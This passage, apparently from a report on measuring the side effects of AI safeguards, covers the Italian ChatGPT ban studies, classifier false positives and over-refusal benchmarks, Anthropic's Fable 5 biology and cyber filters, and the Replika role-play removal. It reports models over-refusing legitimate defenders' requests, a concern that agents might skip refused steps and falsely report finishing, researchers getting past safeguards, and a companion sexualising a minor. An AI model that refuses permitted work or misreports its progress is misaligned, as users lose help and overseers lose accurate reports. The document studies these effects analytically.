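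The company may also replace the model during a six-month holdout. If it updates both groups on the same day, the comparison is still fair, but the result is an average over two models and may not apply to the next one. Outsiders can't run the experiment without the company's help, and even the company sees only what happens inside its own product, so it can't distinguish a refused user who found the answer elsewhere from one who lost interest.

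### Staggered release

A company that is unwilling to leave some users without a safeguard can roll it out to groups of users at different times and compare those who have it with those still waiting. If the order is random, this is nearly as good as a holdout, but the comparison ends when the last group gets the safeguard, so it can't reveal side effects that take longer to develop. If the company instead starts with paying customers or English speakers, the analyst has to assume that, without the safeguard, their outcomes would have changed by the same amount as everyone else's.

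Careless analysis of a staggered rollout can reverse the sign of the estimated effect. Suppose harm starts at 10 in two regions, and a filter lowers it to 9 in its first month and to 7 from the second, as engineers tune it. Region A gets the filter in month one and region B in month two. In month two, harm therefore falls by 2 in region A and by 1 in region B. An analyst who uses region A as the comparison for region B would conclude that the filter added 1 unit of harm. Analysts can avoid this error by comparing each region only with regions that don't yet have the filter, but few of those remain towards the end of the rollout. If a new model arrives halfway through, the early and late regions will also have tested different products.

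### Difference-in-differences

Often nobody has randomised anything, because a government has imposed a measure on one whole country. An analyst can then compare how much an outcome changed there with how much it changed in similar countries:

$$\text{effect} = \left(Y^{\text{after}} - Y^{\text{before}}\right)_{\text{treated}} - \left(Y^{\text{after}} - Y^{\text{before}}\right)_{\text{comparison}}$$

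For example, the share of programmers at work might fall from 23 to 22 percent in a country that bans a chatbot, while it falls from 23 to 20 percent in a neighboring country without a ban because of Easter. The estimated effect of the ban is −1 − (−3) = +2 percentage points. The two countries need not be alike, but the estimate is correct only if both would have changed by the same amount without the ban. Researchers can check whether the trends were parallel before the ban, but not whether they would have stayed parallel without it.

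### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy on 31 March and restored it on 28 April, after adding an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. The target risk was loss of privacy. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that the ban was also an unusual opportunity to measure side effects, because it came without warning and for reasons unrelated to the economy.

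Three studies looked at programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code that keeps a public, timestamped record of activity. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) was the first, published within three weeks of the ban. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced it with a larger study. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed programmers for longer.

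| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 8,193 | 36,358 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period of the main result | 2 working days before, 2 during | 4 working days before, 4 during | 8 weeks before, 4 during, 4 after |
| Main outcome | Publishing a finished program | Any productive work that day; edits accepted by a project | Number of contributions a week |
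| Main finding | Down about 50 percent among users with an employer or other affiliation | Up among less experienced users; experienced users resolved fewer reported problems | Down 6.4 percent |

The 50 percent fall in the 2023 paper applies only to users with an affiliation, and only to whether they published a release, a version of a program that others can install. On an average day, 2.4 percent of these users published one, and the ban lowered this by an estimated 1.2 percentage points. About 960 of the Italian users listed an affiliation, so this amounts to roughly a dozen fewer people publishing a release each day. The 95 percent interval runs from a fall of about 9 percent to one of about 91 percent. Total activity and two broader measures of output did not change significantly, and neither did any measure among users without an affiliation. The effect on releases had disappeared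 by the next three working days.

With so few releases, only an estimated fall of about 40 percent or more could be statistically significant. A significant estimate from a study this small is therefore likely to be exaggerated.

In the 2024 paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky added Spain, studied four times as many users over four days instead of two, and made releases one part of a broad measure of output. They also divided users by account age instead of affiliation. Across all Italian users, output did not change significantly. Among the less experienced half, with accounts opened in 2017 or later, the chance of doing any productive work on a given day rose by 1.9 percentage points from an average of 23.4 percent. Among experienced users, the chance of closing an "issue" (a reported bug or task) fell by 0.8 percentage points from an average of 2.0 percent.

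The paper measures quality as the share of a user's proposed edits that projects accept. Among less experienced users, this share rose by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.6 percent. The average is apparently so low because days when a user had no edits awaiting a decision count as zero. The chance of having at least one edit accepted also rose by 1.2 percentage points, and an alternative measure of the acceptance rate showed no significant change. The measured improvement in quality may therefore be mostly an increase in the number of edits.

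Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that beginners did better without ChatGPT because it had been misleading them. They cite a test in which 52 percent of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and readers overlooked the errors 39 percent of the time. They acknowledge that ChatGPT may instead have been a distraction. Both explanations concern the ChatGPT of early 2023, so we can't infer much from either about banning a current model.

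The two papers contradict each other less than their abstracts suggest. The 2023 data did not show a significant fall in total activity. The fall in releases came mainly from older accounts, which fits the later losses among experienced users. But it also came mainly from users with 15 followers or fewer, whom Kreitmeir and Raschky thought might be less skilled. Whether the ban hurt beginners therefore depends on whether beginners are defined by account age or follower count, both of which are crude measures of skill.

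The later results are also fragile in other ways. Kreitmeir and Raschky tested their analysis by rerunning it as though the ban had started a week early. The test should have shown no effect, but the acceptance measure fell by 0.7 points in Italy relative to the other countries. They use that week as the baseline for the real ban, so part of the later rise may be a return to normal. Without their adjustment for time trends, Italian users as a whole appear to have been significantly more productive during the ban.

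Bonabi and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about beginners, who in their data gained the most productivity from having ChatGPT. They argue, and may well be right, that a few days are too short because software projects go through cycles of design, coding and testing. A difference in measures is a less likely explanation, since the 2024 paper found the same rise among beginners when it counted the amount of work. But the figures in *Beyond Code* need careful reading too, because a real effect of access should usually appear both when the ban began and when it ended. The paper estimates both effects for each of three outcomes, but each headline figure comes from only one of them. Those for productivity (6.4 percent) and for learning new programming languages (8.4 percent) are losses when the ban began, while the one for knowledge sharing (9.6 percent) is a gain when it ended.

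All three studies measure the effect of a partial ban. GitHub's own AI assistant, Copilot, stayed available, and people could reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location. If half of ChatGPT's users got round the ban and the other half lost 10 percent of their output, the average loss would be 5 percent. But setting up a VPN takes time, so some of the early disruption may come from evading the ban. The comparison countries weren't fully isolated from the ban either, because Italians write code with people in France, who may have to wait for the Italians' work.

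### Share prices and financial analysts during the ban

In a 2023 working paper, Bertomeu and colleagues took Italian firms in industries where ChatGPT could do much of the work and compared them with similar firms elsewhere in Europe. The Italian firms lost about 9 percent of their value during Italy's ban on ChatGPT.

The loss of a tool for four weeks doesn't easily explain a 9 percent fall in a firm's value. If a firm is worth 15 years of profit, that fall equals about 16 months of profit. Investors must have been worried about future regulation, or else something unrelated hit those firms in the same month. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the ban damaged confidence, since they saw no notable recovery in the two months after it ended. But prices would also have stayed low if something else had caused the fall.

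The estimate is also relative, so it doesn't measure the total loss to the economy. A gap of 9 points might mean exposed firms lost 9 percent and other firms nothing, or that exposed firms lost 4 percent and their competitors gained 5. Bertomeu and colleagues found no significant change in the Italian market as a whole, although they warn that this is difficult to measure.

The latest version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), has a different subject. It compares financial analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same firms. During the ban, the Italians used less AI, judging by software that detects AI-written text, and issued relatively few earnings forecasts. Forecasts became less accurate, and the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices widened. The 9 percent figure does not appear in the abstract. Comparing analysts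 of the same firm is a better design than comparing firms, because bad news about a firm reaches both groups of analysts.

Bertomeu told WashU, his university's news service, that the early results showed what can go wrong when regulators skip cost-benefit analysis. He may be right that the regulator should have done one, but these studies estimate only side effects. A full analysis would also have to value the privacy that Italians gained, including from the changes OpenAI kept after the ban ended.

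### Synthetic control

When no single country is a good match for the one with the new measure, researchers can use a synthetic control study. They compare that country with a weighted average of several others, choosing the weights so that the average closely matches the country's outcomes before the measure. They have to assume that the two would have stayed close without the measure.

Kreitmeir and Raschky used a variant of this method to study evasion of the ban, with data from the 25 EU countries for which they had figures. On the first working day of the ban, Google searches about VPNs in Italy were 52 points higher than the model predicted, and over the week they averaged 21 points higher. The index runs from 0 to 100 and doesn't measure the share of people searching. The number of people using hidden entry points to Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, rose by about 9 percent, while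 ordinary use of Tor barely changed.

Only one country had the ban, so it is hard to tell how often such gaps arise by chance. A common check is to repeat the analysis for each of the other 24 countries as if it had had the ban. If Italy's gap is the largest of the 25, the p-value is 1/25, or 0.04, the lowest this check can give. Kreitmeir and Raschky used simulations instead. The method also needs several years of data from before the measure, or at least many observations, and they had about three weeks. It can't be used for much of AI safety, because a company that changes its model everywhere on the same day leaves no untreated country to build a comparison from.

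### Before-and-after comparison

The weakest design compares the same people before and after a measure, and assumes that nothing else changed. In the 2023 GitHub data, the total activity of users with an affiliation fell significantly around Easter in Austria and France, which had no ban on ChatGPT. An analyst who looked only at Italian users would have attributed the Easter drop to Italy's ban. With AI products, there is nearly always another possible cause, such as exams, a new model or a rival's launch. GPT-4, for example, came out about two weeks before the ban.

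A before-and-after comparison is more convincing if the outcome had been steady for a long time, changed abruptly on the day the intervention began, and changed back when the intervention ended.

### Rare harms and false alarms

Even a perfect experiment can miss a harm that is rare. Consider a safeguard that halves some severe harm from 1 to 0.5 per 100,000 users. For an 80 percent chance of detecting this with a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, the number of people in each group has to be about

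$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,(p_1 + p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.000015}{0.000005^2} \approx 4.7 \text{ million}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates. Groups of that size would produce about 47 cases without the safeguard and 24 with it. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run this experiment, but a university could not. And the formula assumes that researchers see every case. If they learn of only one in ten, each group needs 47 million people.

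Finding no cases is weaker evidence than people tend to think. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which stays above 5 percent until *p* reaches roughly 3/*n*. A company that tests a feature on 10,000 people without seeing any crises can therefore rule out only rates above about 3 in 10,000. There could still be about 240,000 crises among 800 million users.

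Testing many outcomes raises the risk of false alarms. If a safeguard has no side effects and an analyst tests 20 independent outcomes at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) tested ten outcomes in four overlapping groups of users, so they would expect about two false alarms in 40 tests even if the ban had no effect. After they corrected for multiple testing, the rise in accepted edits among less experienced users was still highly significant. The effect on their main measure of output was not significant (p = 0.18), and neither was the fall in issues closed by experienced users (p = 0.11), although the abstract reports both.

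A correction for multiple tests within one paper can't account for the tests other researchers run on the same event. Gu and Spann (2025), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews*, used the ban to study how many reviews consumers write, and *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (2024) studies the same ban. If twenty teams each test one outcome and only those with a significant result publish, readers will see the false positives without the null results that would help them judge those findings.

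### Deciding in advance what would count as a side effect

Researchers can prevent much of this by publishing their planned outcomes, groups and methods before they see the data. If the first GitHub study had come with such a plan, readers would know whether releases were always meant to be the main outcome or were chosen after the other three showed no effect. Researchers should still report unplanned findings, which may be the most important ones for side effects. With a plan, readers can recognize these findings and treat them as a reason for another study.

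A sensible plan for studying a safeguard has one primary outcome, usually the target risk or the best available stand-in for it, and a short list of *guardrail metrics*. These are outcomes that the safeguard is not meant to improve but must not make much worse, such as the share of legitimate users who give up on a task. Having a single primary outcome keeps the chance of wrongly declaring success at 5 percent.

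Guardrails need a different test, because a small study can easily find "no significant change." A better approach is to set a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest acceptable deterioration, and require the whole confidence interval to stay below it. Suppose 10 percent of legitimate users normally give up, and the company will accept an increase of at most 1 percentage point. In a test with 5,000 people per group, the share rises by 0.4 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.8 to 1.6. The rise is not significant, but the safeguard fails because the interval extends above 1 point. With 30,000 people per group and the same rise, the interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.9, and the safeguard passes.

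The margin is a judgement about how much harm to legitimate users is worth accepting, so a company that sets it alone can make it wide enough for almost any safeguard to pass. But using too many guardrails can lead a company to reject harmless safeguards. If a harmless safeguard has a 90 percent chance of passing each of ten independent guardrail tests, it has only a 35 percent chance of passing all ten. A company that blocked every safeguard that failed even one test would reject about two thirds of the harmless ones, and its users would go without any protection those safeguards offered.

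## Blocked requests and lost help for legitimate users

The most important guardrail metric for a chatbot filter is usually the rate of *false positives*, legitimate requests that the filter treats as harmful. Many filters are *safety classifiers*, small AI systems that check the user's messages, the model's answers, or both, and intervene when an exchange looks dangerous.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains how the company makes a classifier. Staff write rules about what to allow and what to block (recipes for mustard are allowed, but recipes for mustard gas are not). A language model uses these rules to write many example requests and answers, which are used to train the classifier to tell allowed content from blocked content. A contractor supplies extra harmless requests to reduce false positives.

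### What moving the threshold costs

A trained classifier typically scores how dangerous each exchange looks, and the company chooses the threshold above which to block. If it lowers the threshold, the classifier misses fewer harmful requests but blocks more legitimate ones. The table uses invented error rates for a chatbot that receives 1,000,000 requests, 10 of them harmful.

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Legitimate requests flagged | Harmful requests stopped | Legitimate requests blocked | Blocked for each one stopped |
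|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 8 | 1,000 | 125 |
| Middle | 95% | 0.5% | 9.5 | 5,000 | 526 |
| Low | 99% | 3% | 9.9 | 30,000 | 3,030 |

At the middle threshold, the classifier correctly allows 99.5 percent of legitimate requests, yet it blocks about 526 of them for each harmful request it stops, because harmful requests are so rare. If 1,000 of the million requests were harmful instead of 10, the same classifier would block only about 5 legitimate requests for each harmful one it stopped. So a company can't work out this ratio by testing the classifier alone. It also has to know how many of its users mean harm, which is difficult to find out.

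The last column gives averages, which understate how many legitimate requests the final step blocks for each harmful one it stops. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one stops 0.4 more harmful requests and blocks 25,000 more legitimate ones, a ratio of 62,500 to one. That ratio would be absurd for a filter against fraudulent letters but might be reasonable for one against pandemics, depending on how much weight each outcome gets.

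A company can also build a better classifier, which blocks fewer legitimate requests without missing more harmful ones. Users can't distinguish this from a higher blocking threshold, because they get blocked less often in both cases. To tell which happened, an outsider also needs to know how the share of missed harmful requests changed.

### Published refusal and computing costs

According to Anthropic, an early prototype of its classifiers refused too many harmless queries and took too much computing to be practical. The version it announced in February 2025 added 23.7 percent to the computing required and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. In Anthropic's sample of 5,000 conversations, that increase amounts to about 19 extra refusals, too few to rule out chance.

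Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage design that uses less computing. First, a simple probe screens every exchange by reading the model's internal activations, which are numbers the model already computes as it writes. The probe passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier, which makes the final decision. The probe can be set to flag too many exchanges, because a false alarm at this stage uses some extra computing but doesn't lead to a refusal. For example, if the probe flagged 2 percent of harmless exchanges and the classifier blocked one in 40 of those, users would see refusals in 0.05 percent of harmless exchanges.

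The system refused 0.05 percent of harmless queries during a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic puts the extra computing at roughly 1 percent, and *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on the new system, reports that it needs a fortieth of the computing of a simpler design that reads whole exchanges. This saving benefits all users, because they share the burden of a classifier's extra computing even if it never flags them. Anthropic also claims an 87 percent drop in refusals, but that is less certain because it is measured from the 0.38 figure, which may have been due to chance.

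A false positive rate averaged over all traffic doesn't show which users get blocked. Suppose a classifier has a false positive rate of 0.05 percent and wrongly blocks 500 of a million requests. If microbiologists send 1,000 of the million requests and receive half of the false positives, they lose a quarter of their requests, while everyone else loses about one in 4,000.

### Over-refusal benchmarks

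Researchers study these harder cases with over-refusal benchmarks, which are sets of harmless requests that look dangerous. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which a programmer would ask to stop a program. Two common benchmarks are XSTest and OR-Bench. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used 214 prompts from XSTest and 962 from OR-Bench, and had another language model label each reply as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal. The over-refusal rate is the share of replies with either refusal label.

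Refusal rates, and how much safety training raises them, depend heavily on which prompts researchers use. In *UpSafe°C* (2025), conventional safety training raised a model's rate of full refusals by about half on a hard set from OR-Bench, from 26 to 40 percent, and quadrupled it on English prompts from another benchmark, MORBench, from 3 to 12 percent.

The new training method in *UpSafe°C* lowered full refusals on the hard set from 40 to 30 percent, mostly by turning them into partial refusals. Full compliance rose by only one percentage point. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the partial refusals contain. Many may have been useful, since their median length was 2,227 characters, compared with 48 for full refusals and 2,787 for full answers, but length alone can't establish that.

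A developer who tests a safeguard only on ordinary questions can miss its side effects. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports that two defences led a model to refuse fewer than 1 percent of standard science, mathematics and coding questions, but raised its refusal rate on XSTest by 8 and 16 percentage points.

Older over-refusal benchmarks are mostly too easy for newer models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 5,914 benign prompts and found the classic over-refusal sets "close to saturated", so they can no longer distinguish between good models. The paper logged blocks by the companies' own classifiers separately. A model can score very well on an over-refusal benchmark while a classifier in front of it still blocks requests from many people.

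### Students defending a network

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 real exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which teams of students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request therefore had a legitimate purpose. The researchers work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers.

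The models refused 291 of the requests, or 12.2 percent. This count also includes deflections and vague answers, although *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes it as outright refusals only. The refusal rate was 43.8 percent for system hardening (making a system's settings more secure), 34.3 percent for malware analysis, 22.7 percent for vulnerability assessment and 18.9 percent for incident response. The models refused no requests for help with analysing logs.

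Requests that contained one of 11 attack-related words, such as "exploit" or "payload", were 2.72 times as likely to be refused as other requests (30.5 versus 11.2 percent). But the totals imply that only about 120 requests contained such a word, so these requests account for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals. The researchers compared different requests rather than two wordings of the same request, so the ones with these words may also have asked for riskier things.

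Another analysis in the paper suggests that the models respond more to the general meaning of a request than to particular words. Campbell and colleagues tried to predict which requests would be refused, scoring their predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on attack words and claims of authorisation together scored 0.572, while those based on a numerical representation of the whole text scored 0.827.

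Students who claimed to be authorised were refused more often than those who didn't (21.8 versus 11.6 percent). The researchers suggest that models may have learned to associate such claims with attacks because attackers make them too. If so, the association is reasonable, since anyone can claim to be on the defending team. Verifying users' identities before the conversation starts would make more sense than relying on their claims.

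The study's method of counting refusals is also unreliable. It used a program that searched for phrases such as "I'm unable to". When three of the researchers labelled 200 responses by hand, they counted 35 percent as refusals, while the program had counted half. The researchers therefore describe their published rates as upper bounds.

That conclusion doesn't quite follow. The reported figures imply that people confirmed 65 of the 100 responses that the program flagged as refusals, and found 5 refusals among the 100 that it didn't flag. These 200 responses are not a typical sample, because half of them were flagged, compared with only 12.2 percent of the full dataset. If the same proportions held throughout, there would be about 189 real refusals among the 291 flagged responses and 105 among the other 2,099, for a total of 294, or 12.3 percent. The overall rate may therefore be about right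 by luck, but roughly a third of the flagged responses would not be refusals, which makes the comparisons between tasks less trustworthy.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent of requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2 percent and Llama 3.3 refused 6.6 percent. The study is good evidence that safety training can obstruct defenders, but all three models date from 2024, so it provides little evidence of how often current models refuse defenders' requests. It also doesn't show that the refusals harmed anyone's defence. The researchers describe a method for comparing each team's refusal rate with its score in the competition, but they don't report the result.

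Refusals could do more harm with autonomous agents. A student who gets a refusal can do the work by hand, but Campbell and colleagues worry that an agent might skip the refused step and report that it had finished.

### Why Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests. Users whose requests were blocked usually got an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, rather than a refusal. At launch, Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average.

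The 5 percent figure counts sessions, while the 0.05 percent for the newer classifiers counts queries, so the two are not directly comparable despite the hundredfold gap. If each session had 50 queries and the classifiers flagged one query in a thousand at random, they would interrupt 4.9 percent of sessions. The 5 percent also includes sessions in which the classifiers were right to block a request.

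Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Its assessments had found that Fable 5 could give a malicious person significant help unavailable elsewhere. American intelligence agencies think several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes, and sophisticated users know how to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research.

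Even an honest classifier designer can find it hard to separate dangerous requests from legitimate ones. People who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic concluded that missing a dangerous request could be catastrophic, while a false positive would send the user to a weaker model.

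Anthropic also argues that it would otherwise have held the model back for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. If so, the broad filter had a large helpful side effect, because it let people in every other field use Fable 5 sooner. Biologists were no worse off than they would have been during a delay, since they could still use the older model. The broad filter looks much worse than an immediate release with a more precise filter, but Anthropic did not have one ready.

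### The safety margin in cybersecurity

Anthropic took a similar approach to cybersecurity. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block to miss fewer harmful ones. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It later published the four categories that its cybersecurity classifiers should distinguish.

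| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses), writing code that exploits a flaw | Block until Anthropic can better check who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
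| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates, studying for a certificate | Allow, although some false positives remain |

In June, the American government forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. Anthropic brought the model back on 1 July with a new classifier, added because outside researchers had got the model to identify some software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic said the new classifier flagged more harmless requests than before during routine coding and debugging.

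The marginal risk in that case seems to have been small. Anthropic tested other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same flaws, and it described the work as routine defence. On Anthropic's own evidence, the new classifier therefore had little direct benefit against attackers, and it made the model less useful to programmers. It may still have been worthwhile if it helped return the model to use.

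### The security researchers' objection

In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Katie Moussouris argues that the new classifier helps attackers more than it helps defenders. Moussouris founded the company and earlier set up Microsoft's first scheme for paying outsiders who report flaws. She points out that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence. Attackers can use open, foreign or other American models, so the classifier slows only the people who follow its rules. Software flaws remain whether or not a model helps anyone find them, and every delay in fixing them gives attackers more time.

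Moussouris compares the filters with American export controls on strong encryption in the 1990s. Those controls led browsers and web services to ship with weak encryption, which made it easier for criminals to steal data. She also expects other American companies to adopt equally sensitive filters so that the government doesn't single them out. Defenders would then have fewer alternatives. She would keep some guardrails and remove those most likely to obstruct defenders. Campbell and colleagues share her concern that attackers can choose tools without such restrictions.

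The objection is strongest for work that other models can do, and Anthropic's tests support it there. It is weaker for flaws that only the most capable model can find, because an attacker who can't use Fable 5 has no other model that can find them. It is weaker still in biology, because a software company can often fix a flaw within days, but nobody can protect a whole population against a new pathogen that quickly. Settling the dispute over cybersecurity would require comparing the attacks the filter prevents with the repairs it delays, and neither side offers an estimate of either.

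### How much the later changes helped

In August 2026, Anthropic retrained its biology classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses. In the company's tests, about 85 percent fewer biology queries fell back to a weaker model. People can now ask Fable 5 about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology with far fewer interruptions, but the system still sends questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Claude Opus 5.

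The next version, Fable 5.1, came with more precise cybersecurity classifiers and permission to look for software flaws, but not to write code that exploits them. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Code, the company's programming tool, will have about 60 percent fewer interventions per session.

Both figures are encouraging but hard to interpret as measures of accuracy. Part of the 60 percent fall comes from Anthropic changing its rules to allow a type of request it used to block. The same announcement elsewhere describes the figure as a fall in false positives, which is different from a fall in interventions.

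The 85 percent figure has also changed meaning. In the August post, it referred to all biology-related fallbacks, and in the later announcement it refers to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Anthropic checked that the new biology classifier would still "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use research, but it did not publish the share of harmful requests that get through. Without that share, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better classifier and how much from a higher threshold.

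The harm from each block depends on how much better the blocked model is than its replacement. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5 scored 24.7 percent and Opus 5 scored 29.0 percent. The uncertainty was about 4 points for each score, so a researcher sent to Opus 5 probably lost little on tasks of this kind. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6 percent, which makes the same block much more costly. (These scores slightly blur the comparison, because the classifiers were on during the tests and Opus 5 did some of Fable's biology tasks.)

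Some scientists may be losing a lot of useful help. Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, designed proteins to attach to 12 biological targets. Anthropic reports that nearly half of the designs worked, compared with 10 to 15 percent typically in the field. Most biologists can't use the model for this. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledged that the company's most capable model blocked life science research and called an access programme for scientists one of the company's highest priorities.

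The filters also make it hard for outsiders to measure what users are getting. According to The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a score without the classifiers describes a model the public can't use, while a score with them may be out of date as soon as Anthropic adjusts them. Users can at least see when a classifier intervenes. By contrast, Fable 5's limits on requests about AI research were hidden until Anthropic apologised and agreed to make them visible, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

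### Verified access and its costs

A company can check who its users are and relax its classifiers for those it trusts, instead of guessing a stranger's intentions from the text of a request. Anthropic runs one such program for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims.

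Verification can reduce false positives without weakening the filter for everyone else. In the earlier example, the classifier blocks 5,000 legitimate requests. If 3,000 of these come from professionals, and verified users account for two thirds of those 3,000, verification reduces the number of blocked legitimate requests to 3,000, while the public filter still catches 95 percent of harmful requests. The risk is that an impostor, or a thief who takes over a verified account, gets a capable model with fewer safeguards.

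Anthropic's precautions against this burden honest applicants. The *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers of access, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized. Applicants must prove their identity, describe their work and attest to their security controls. Most must also let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. By 15 December 2026, users in the Defense tier must also adopt a stronger login method and stop using API keys, the passwords that let one program call another.

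Anthropic aims to reply to applications within seven business days. A company that applies on a Monday, in the middle of an attack, might wait until Wednesday of the following week. Customers who use the Mythos models through another company's cloud service should expect to wait about five more business days after approval. Organisations that apply in advance avoid most of this problem, but they have to know they will need access.

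Legitimate users may need special access for fairly ordinary work. Anthropic's published categories listed malware analysis (taking malware apart to understand it) as a benign use that the classifiers should not block. By October, the programme's help page warned that the classifiers might interrupt this work for users without special access. In the student competition, malware analysis had the second-highest refusal rate of any task.

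Some people can't get full access at all. Independent researchers can apply only for the Defense tier. Anthropic may turn away organisations if it can't confirm who they are, if their main business isn't defence, or if it thinks somebody could force them to hand over their access. It is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every new applicant for the Specialized tier.

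Moussouris predicts that most of the organisations in greatest need of help will never qualify for Mythos. A small hospital without security staff, for example, would probably hire an outside firm. That firm needs separate approval before it can use its special access on the hospital's systems. If the firm instead wants to sell the hospital a scanner built on the model, it can only register interest, because Anthropic is not yet reviewing applications for such products.

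## Protections for young and distressed users

Safeguards for people who talk to a chatbot because they have nobody else could do more good than most other safeguards, and also more harm. The chatbot may be making these users worse, but they may find no substitute for it, whereas a biologist who can't get an answer from a chatbot can usually ask a colleague. OpenAI estimates that more than a million of its users each week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, so even a small effect in either direction would matter.

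| Measure | How it could help | How it could hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis message, referral or alert | The user calls a helpline, or a parent steps in. | The user feels dismissed and stops confiding. The alert reaches a parent who is part of the problem. |
| Routing to a stricter model | A model less inclined to play along handles the riskiest exchanges. | A familiar voice turns cold in the middle of a painful conversation. |
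| Age prediction or age checks | Minors get the protected version even if they lie about their age. | Adults get the teenage version, or hand over identity documents to escape it. |
| Ban on open-ended companion chat for minors | Teenagers avoid sexual role-play and dependence, and see more of their friends. | They lose comfort and a creative outlet, or move to a less protected service. |
| Withdrawal of a model | Users stop relying on a model that flatters them. | Users grieve, and some lose their main source of support. |

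### The removal of erotic role-play from Replika

Replika is an app that gives each user a single AI companion, and roughly half of its users have a romantic relationship with theirs. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Users had also complained about this. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) includes one user's account of a companion that continued sexual role-play after the user mentioned being a minor. The company strengthened its age checks, but it also removed erotic role-play worldwide, including for adults who had paid for it, and companions that used to flirt now answered "let's change the subject".

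In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) collected 12,793 posts made in Reddit forums about Replika in January and February 2023.

| | Before the removal | After the removal |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts with mental health phrases, such as "I feel alone" | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
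| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The researchers repeated the comparison for the same weeks of 2022 and for a different Replika update in June 2023. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after the removal of erotic role-play, but fell by 1 and 4 points in these two comparisons. So the anger was probably neither seasonal nor a reaction that any update would have provoked.

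The mental health result is weaker because it rests on 67 posts. When the researchers read 100 posts that mentioned problems such as depression, only 34 explicitly described mental health struggles, so a search for phrases probably exaggerates the number. But 32 of those 34 blamed the change to Replika. The figures also don't give a rate of harm among users, because contented users had little reason to post. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the study can't establish causation. Nobody measured the intended benefit by counting the minors who were spared sexual conversations.

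In a later experiment, researchers asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Users who imagined that it had made their companion cold scored 51 out of 100 for mourning, compared with 8 for those whose companion stayed the same. The score after the cold update fell to 39 when the company also offered the old version back. Replika made a similar offer in March 2023 to people who had joined before February. Offering the old version back is sensible when adults lose a feature to protect minors, but it defeats the purpose of the update if the old version was harming the people who want it back.

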